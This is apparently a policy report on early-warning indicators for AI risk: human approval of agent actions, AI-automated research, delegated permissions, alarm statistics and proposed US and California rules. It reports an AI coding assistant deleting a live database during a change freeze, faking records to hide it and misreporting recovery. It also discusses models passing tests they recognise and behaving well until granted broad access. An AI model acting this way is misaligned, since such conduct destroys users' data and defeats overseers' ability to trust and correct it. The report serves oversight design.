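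The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own work was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check. Still, the catch rate was so low that even if the true rate were much higher, human approval of individual commands would not look like a strong safeguard.

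Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. The 39% figure does not measure how well users spot danger, because many of the plans were probably rejected over a preference about how to do the work.

An auditor should therefore sort the logged requests by how serious their consequences are before calculating anything. A median review time of four seconds is ambiguous across 1,000 mixed requests, but it would be hard to excuse across 30 irreversible payments.

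### AI research done by AI

AI research is the most consequential work to delegate to AI, because a fault in it could pass into every later model and faster research leaves people less time to find the fault. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed figures in autumn 2026, mostly about speed.

Staff from the evaluator METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

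Part of the evidence was Anthropic's capability index, whose scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR subjectively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

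Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to the redactions and to the report's timing, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Salvaggio also calls the report commissioned, but METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. METR's estimate deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but less than a result others could reproduce.

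Anthropic's reports show that whether a threshold has been crossed can depend on rounding. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version called it plausible that the overall speedup did exceed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

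OpenAI measured its own progress in two 2026 publications, both titled *Research acceleration*. In the first, published in September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second, published in November, covers spending on agents, how researchers divide their time, and the code and experiments they produce.

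In the November results, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. These results are compatible with the September announcement only if human direction still contributes a good deal to the longer tasks. The agents did best at checking training runs, with 79% success. Companies may therefore delegate that job early, which could let an AI system affect the compute records that outsiders rely on.

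| Measure | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at one's own work, informal staff polls | Anthropic, October 2026 | 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Output, median estimate of 130 research staff | Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Growth in capability scores | Anthropic, since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
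| Research tasks of two to four hours finished without help | OpenAI, November 2026 | 46% |

The first four rows differ because writing code faster does not make a training run finish sooner or a bad idea succeed. Anthropic thinks the code figure overstates the true gain in output, which it puts somewhat below 4. Self-reports are especially weak evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, and METR's staff gave the lowest answers. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that month, METR (2026) objected to the company's staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

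All five rows describe speed or skill rather than authority. An engineer could merge eight times as much code and still choose every experiment. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment, which gave them most of the authority a junior research team would have. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

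A useful record would show, for each experiment, whether a person or an AI system chose it, started it and judged the result, and how much compute it used. The allocation logs that Dean and Larsen propose would already identify the agent that started each job. Recording compute matters because agents might start 70% of a company's experiments but use only 20% of its experimental compute if people keep the large runs for themselves.

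### California's proposed cap

California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the governor describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The state could also order an emergency shutdown, and companies would have to disclose more about how far they have automated AI research. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that the governor offered the recommendations as a blueprint for legislation, so they are not yet law.

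"Without human input" would make a poor legal test. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, and a company that had could avoid the definition by having one employee approve each training run. A cap that applied only once human input reached zero would come too late to preserve much control. Legislators could instead limit the share of research compute that AI systems direct without a person's decision, and require people to make certain decisions themselves, such as starting a large run or changing how a model is monitored.

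### Trust and reduced checking

An AI system influences this indicator mainly by seeming reliable. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Growing trust may not explain all of this difference, because people who were comfortable with the tool from the start are more likely to reach 750 sessions. Following the same users over time would show how much of the difference comes from growing trust.

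Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. But an interruption isn't always a safety check. In 17% of interruptions, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

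Checking an AI's work less can be reasonable. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less checking becomes dangerous when use grows faster than reliability. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and reviewers catch 17% of the harmful ones. Then 83 get through. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable and reviewers relax until they catch only 5%, about ten get through. But if users respond by giving it ten times as much work, 95 get through, more than the original 83.

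This example assumes the system really is reliable. A system that behaved well only until it had broad access would earn the same trust, and the records of its good behaviour would be accurate. The permissions log would still record its growing access, which is a good reason to track access separately from performance.

AI can also take over the checking. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and a person steps in only if the agent asks or cannot make progress. Approval rates from before and after that date are therefore not comparable.

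By Anthropic's figures, this made the product safer. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, and people caught only six that it missed. Yet the authority to approve the agent's actions has passed from many separate people to one AI system, made by the same company as the agent. Delegated authority can therefore rise even as everyday accidents become rarer, and a flaw shared by the agent and the check could let the same harmful action through everywhere.

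### How developers can understate authority

The simplest way to hand authority to an AI is nominal sign-off, in which a person approves its actions without properly reviewing them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists meaningless approvals as an unsolved problem at the approver level, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who cannot meet the conditions for oversight should not count as oversight. An auditor can check for nominal sign-off by comparing the number of approvals with the time a proper review takes. If a review takes five minutes, one person can complete at most 96 in an eight-hour day, so a log that credits one employee with 1,000 in a day shows that most were not properly reviewed.

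Broad permissions granted once are harder to see, because actions under a standing rule never produce a request. Suppose the agent in the earlier example took 10,000 actions, 9,000 of them under such a rule. The log would still contain 1,000 requests, 98% of them approved, but a person would have decided on only a tenth of the actions. Companies should report human decisions as a share of all actions, and standing permissions should expire unless someone renews them.

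A company can also describe delegated work as assistance. An engineer might ask an agent to improve some training code. The agent picks an approach, runs 40 experiments and recommends a change, which the engineer accepts. The company could truthfully say that the agent assisted the engineer, although the agent made nearly every decision. An auditor could sample such projects and ask what the person decided or changed.

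A company may want to overstate AI's share of its research to impress investors, or understate it to keep regulators away. Requiring companies to use the same figure, with the same definition, in both financial and safety reports would make the figure harder to skew for either audience.

### How early a rise in authority shows

The authority people give AI usually lags behind its capability. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but the 99.9th percentile of working time in Claude Code was only about 42 minutes. These figures are only loosely comparable because the first measures task difficulty and the second measures how long the agent ran. Better evidence is that the longest working times grew smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each one, which suggests that users' habits limited the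 agent more than its abilities did.

A capability test will often give earlier warning that a system could do something dangerous, while a record of authority will show when somebody has put it in a position to do so. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as independence from the user and capability as performance on benchmarks, so either can rise without the other. For example, Anthropic announced a new default on August 7 and introduced it a week later. The change gave many users' agents more freedom but left the models the same, so no capability test would have registered it.

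The amount of warning depends on which component of AI authority is measured. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, slowly enough for a regulator to notice and respond. A single administrator, however, can grant a dangerous permission without notice. Measurements of research acceleration give the latest warning. METR had about a year of scores from after October 2025 and still could not narrow its estimate beyond 1.5 to 2.8. Records of who chooses and judges experiments could reveal a handover while it is still under way.

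In principle, people can also take authority back much faster than they can remove a capability, but they may not want to. When METR (2026) tried to repeat a trial comparing developers' speed with and without AI, it found that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some others.

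## Setting alarm levels and combining the indicators

A compute figure or a permissions log is useful as a warning only if someone has decided in advance which reading should cause concern and how to respond. Intelligence agencies have planned this way since the early Cold War, using a method called indications and warning.

### Indications and warning

Analysts start with a specific danger, such as an invasion, and list what they would expect to see if it were approaching. Each item on the list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. For example, moving bridging equipment towards a river could be an indicator, and a satellite photograph of the equipment arriving would be an indication. Planners also write responses in advance, so that one or more indications can trigger a response.

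Writing the list early makes it harder to explain evidence away later, but not impossible. In the spring of 1973, Egypt massed forces near the Suez Canal and Israel raised its readiness at great expense, but no attack came. When Egyptian forces massed again that October, Israeli military intelligence believed almost until the attack that they were on exercise. Israel was watching the right things, but the earlier false alarm had made the harmless explanation more convincing.

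In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology applied the method to loss of control over AI. It held four closed meetings with people from AI companies, research organisations and universities, interviewed researchers and engineers, and ran two simulated crises. It then proposed seven indicators, including scheming and drift in behaviour, and a scale of warning levels.

| Level | Conditions |
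|---|---|
| 0 | No indicator observed in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
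| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

All seven of the institute's indicators are behavioural, though some evidence for two of them would come from records outside the model. Unusual network connections could reveal that a system was acquiring resources without permission, and unlogged changes to a model could reveal drift. But these records still describe what the system did, not the compute its developer has or the access people have given it.

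Military warning covers more than behaviour. The American military's definition of an indicator, which the institute quotes, includes an adversary's capability as well as its intention. Moving troops and equipment, much like building a data centre, is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Adding external indicators would bring the AI version closer to the military method.

The institute's scale also tends to rise late, because every level from 3 up depends on incidents in real use. An incident can also fit two levels. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion, and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. This belongs at level 2 as an isolated incident, but concealment and measurable harm are conditions for level 4. An organisation that adopts the scale should decide beforehand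 whether meeting one of the level 4 conditions is enough to assign level 4.

A list of external indicators could start much earlier. Suppose the danger is that a developer hands most of its AI research to agents that nobody supervises closely. Years before that happened, the developer would need contracts for power and chips. Later, research would take a growing share of its compute, agents would get standing permission to start large training runs, and people would spend less time reviewing each experiment.

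Some of these signs would also appear if nothing were wrong. For example, a company also needs chips to serve customers. A sign belongs on the list only if it is more likely when the danger is approaching than when it isn't. How much more likely it is determines how seriously to take the alarm.

### What an alarm means

Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and an alarm goes off for 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous. The alarm catches 16 of them and misses 4, but it also goes off for 98 of the 980 safe models. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14%, are for dangerous models.

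The same calculation is shorter with odds.

Odds after the alarm = odds before × (share of dangerous models flagged ÷ share of safe models flagged)

The odds that the model is dangerous are 2 to 98 before the alarm. The alarm is eight times as likely to go off for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so the odds afterwards are 16 to 98.

An alarm that is usually false can still be useful, because it cuts the number of models a regulator must examine to find a dangerous one from 50, on average, to about seven. A flagged model has a 14% chance of being dangerous, which is a good reason to test it closely but a poor reason to ban it.

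A second check can make an alarm much more reliable. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, it will also flag about 13 of the 16 dangerous models and 10 of the 98 safe ones that set off the first alarm, so about 57% of double alarms are real. However, a regulator who waits for both alarms misses about 7 dangerous models instead of 4. A regulator who acts on either alarm misses about 1, but only 9% of the alarms are real.

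The results also depend heavily on how common dangerous models are.

| Dangerous models per 1,000 | Single alarms that are real | Double alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 57% |
| 100 | 47% | 88% |

Nobody knows what share of AI models are dangerous, or how many of those a given compute threshold would flag. A regulator could gradually estimate both by recording the result of every examination, including examinations of some models that set off no alarm.

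The 57% figure assumes that the two alarms make unrelated errors, but training compute and spending are linked because larger training runs cost more. A spending alarm will go off for nearly every model that has set off the compute alarm, whether or not the model is dangerous. If it goes off for 95% of the dangerous models and 95% of the others, about 15 real alarms and 93 false ones remain, so the share that is real is still 14%.

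To avoid this mistake, the analyst should measure the second indicator's accuracy only among models that have already set off the first. By that test, chip deliveries, power use and spending probably add little to what training compute shows about danger. They are still worth collecting, because checking the compute record against them can reveal that it is false.

Delegated authority should add more information, since a company can give a small model broad permissions or a large model narrow ones. But companies may give their most capable models the most access, so authority and compute are not completely independent either.

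Behavioural tests provide a different kind of evidence, but a dangerous model may recognise them. Suppose a test would normally catch 80% of dangerous models, but half of them recognise it and pass. The test then catches only about 6 of the 16 dangerous models that the compute alarm flagged. If passing the test cancelled the compute alarm, about 14 of the 20 dangerous models would go unrestricted, including the 4 that the alarm missed. Failing such a test is a good reason to restrict a model, but passing it shouldn't cancel precautions based on external readings.

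### Subtracting the delays

Even a correct alarm helps only if there is time to act on it.

Usable warning = notice − time to collect the data − time to decide − time before the measure takes effect

Suppose an indicator gives 18 months of notice. Officials take three months to collect the data and three to decide, and the measure takes effect 18 months later. The usable warning is 18 − 3 − 3 − 18 = −6 months, so the measure comes six months too late.

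The 18-month wait comes from a real proposal, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that three members of the US House of Representatives released in early December 2026. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, limit how fast a developer's capabilities or development inputs grow. A limit on inputs such as compute could rely entirely on external indicators. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

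The calculation above would apply if Congress passed the bill only after an alarm, and three months is an optimistic estimate for Congress to decide. But the 18-month delay happens only once. If the law were already in force, the same alarm would leave 12 months, less whatever time companies needed to comply. This is a strong reason to create the powers before an alarm.

A compute threshold in the law would also become outdated during the wait. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls about fivefold in 18 months. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP when the law passed would take about 2 × 10^25 when most of the law took effect.

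Under the draft's emergency exception, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a targeted power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. An external reading taken months ahead will rarely show that a danger is immediate, so during the first 18 months the government would have little power to act on early warnings, though it could act on late ones.

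The table shows the approximate notice that different indicators give, minus each delay. The 24-month delay is for a new law, and the 6-month delay is for an existing power that officials can use as soon as they decide.

| Indicator | Notice, months | Left after a 24-month delay | Left after a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power connection | 24 to 60 | 0 to 36 | 18 to 54 |
| Data centre construction | 12 to 36 | −12 to 12 | 6 to 30 |
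| Planned training compute | About 8 | −16 | 2 |
| Wider permissions for an agent | Almost none | −24 | −6 |

The warning time from power and construction indicators runs until the site is in use, and the warning time from training compute runs until the model's release. Only power connections and some construction projects still leave time to act after a 24-month delay, and these indicators reveal the least about a particular model. A legislature that waits for more specific evidence will usually act too late.

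Officials can shorten the delays by collecting data continuously, agreeing in advance how to respond to each reading, and automating changes to agents' permissions.

Another option is to set the alarm at a lower level. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, halving a compute threshold gives five or six months of extra notice, roughly enough to close the gap in the example. It also produces more false alarms. There would be less extra notice, or none, if developers advanced mainly through better methods, as Anthropic did with several Claude models in 2026.

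### Three designs

A regulator could use a fixed threshold, revise the threshold on a schedule, or use several external indicators to choose which models to test closely.

| Design | What it misses | Whom it burdens | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Capable models trained with less compute, and more of them each year | Every developer above the threshold, including those whose models are no longer near the frontier | Train just below the threshold, or distil a larger model |
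| Threshold revised on a schedule | Sudden improvements between revisions | Developers that have to change their plans, and the agency that does the review | Finish a run before the new threshold applies, or withhold data that reviewers need |
| External indicators that select models for testing | Models with low readings on every indicator, and dangerous models that pass the tests | Mainly large developers, and a regulator that needs skilled testers | Keep each reading just below its alarm level, or train the model to do well on the tests |

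A fixed threshold is the easiest to follow, because a developer can tell before training whether the rule will apply. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, used a fixed threshold that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any substantial later modification, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Counting modifications prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting a model's training into smaller stages, but it doesn't help when better methods reduce the total number of operations needed.

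Scheduled revision can keep up with steady progress. If the aim is to control a capability already known to be dangerous, the law could include a formula that lowers the threshold each year. If the threshold fell by a factor of three annually, 10^26 FLOP would become about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Developers would know each year's threshold in advance. The regulator would still need the power to revise the threshold early, because methods sometimes improve suddenly.

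The design with several indicators could work in three steps. Developers would notify the regulator of every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and of any smaller model with an unusually low pretraining loss or unusually broad permissions. The regulator would choose models for close testing, giving priority to those with high readings on indicators that don't share a cause. The test results would then help determine the restrictions. A model could be selected because of its permissions even if its training compute was low, which neither of the simpler designs allows.

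Developers would have an incentive to keep every reading slightly below its alarm level. The FRONTIER Act summary describes a partial remedy, which is to sort large developers into tiers by how much they and their affiliates spend on AI development over 36 months. A company therefore couldn't drop into a lower tier just by moving costs to a subsidiary or delaying some until the next year.

Randomly testing models that set off no alarm would also help. In the example with 1,000 models, 886 set off no alarm, and 4 of those are dangerous. If the regulator tested a random 5% of the 886, about 44 models, with a test that catches 80% of dangerous ones, it would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one dangerous model. That is a low chance in any one year, but developers could no longer be sure that low readings would keep their models from being tested. After several years, the results would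 help the regulator estimate how many dangerous models the external indicators miss.

Using several indicators is the best of the three designs if the regulator has enough skilled testers and good tests. Both may be scarce. In a June review of OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the blueprint's evaluations of severe risks and outside audits rely on methods that do not exist yet. Until those methods exist, a fixed threshold with a few firm duties may achieve more than an elaborate system of superficial tests. The regulator could still collect readings from the other indicators, so that it has several years of data when better tests arrive.

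Each design also needs a suitable definition of a reportable incident, as California's law showed when it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

### Who should hold the data

California's SB 53 leaves most of the evidence with the companies. They design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government can check what they report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to the dilemma that acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, but acting too late can leave people exposed to serious harm.

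This arrangement makes sense for technical evidence that only the developer understands. It is riskier for alarm readings, because the company an alarm would restrict also decides how to calculate the reading and when to send it. Cloud providers and utilities should therefore send their figures directly to the government body that can act on them, and the developer should send its own. An outside auditor should keep a second copy of all the figures, which would make it harder for officials to ignore an inconvenient alarm or for a company to revise an old figure.

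Most of the readings can stay confidential, since they reveal commercial plans and would interest foreign intelligence services. The alarm levels should be public, along with how often models cross them. The federal government has not followed this principle. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the government missed a model it should have tested.

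Developers have to know a threshold to comply with it, so in practice keeping it secret mainly stops the public from checking compliance. Secrecy could prevent developers from aiming just below the threshold only if it were kept from them too.

The bills in Congress also differ over who does the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, rely on independent verification organisations. Private testers may be easier to recruit, but they add a step between the reading and the official who can respond. A law that uses them should require them to report an alarm to that official within a few days.

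### The audit commitments of December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have already agreed to hire outside auditors. These six companies are behind the White House's September accord on AI, a self-regulatory plan that Duball covers in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December they agreed that by December 31, 2026, each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review its compliance.

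*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are meant to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that models do not access systems in unexpected ways. Monitoring alignment relies largely on the models' behaviour. Monitoring access could include an external indicator if auditors compare the permissions each model holds with those it has used. However, auditors may never see a company's compute records unless their contract provides for it.

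The main benefit for early warning is that somebody outside the company could collect data sooner. In the earlier example, an auditor already on site might reduce data collection from three months to two weeks. The measure would then come three and a half months late instead of six. Auditors can't shorten the time the government takes to decide or the 18-month wait.

The auditors may also lack independence. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells AI audits, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, but the problem is real, because an auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to avoid raising an alarm. The contracts could reduce this pressure by requiring the auditor to report a crossed alarm level directly to the government and barring the company from dismissing the auditor for doing so.
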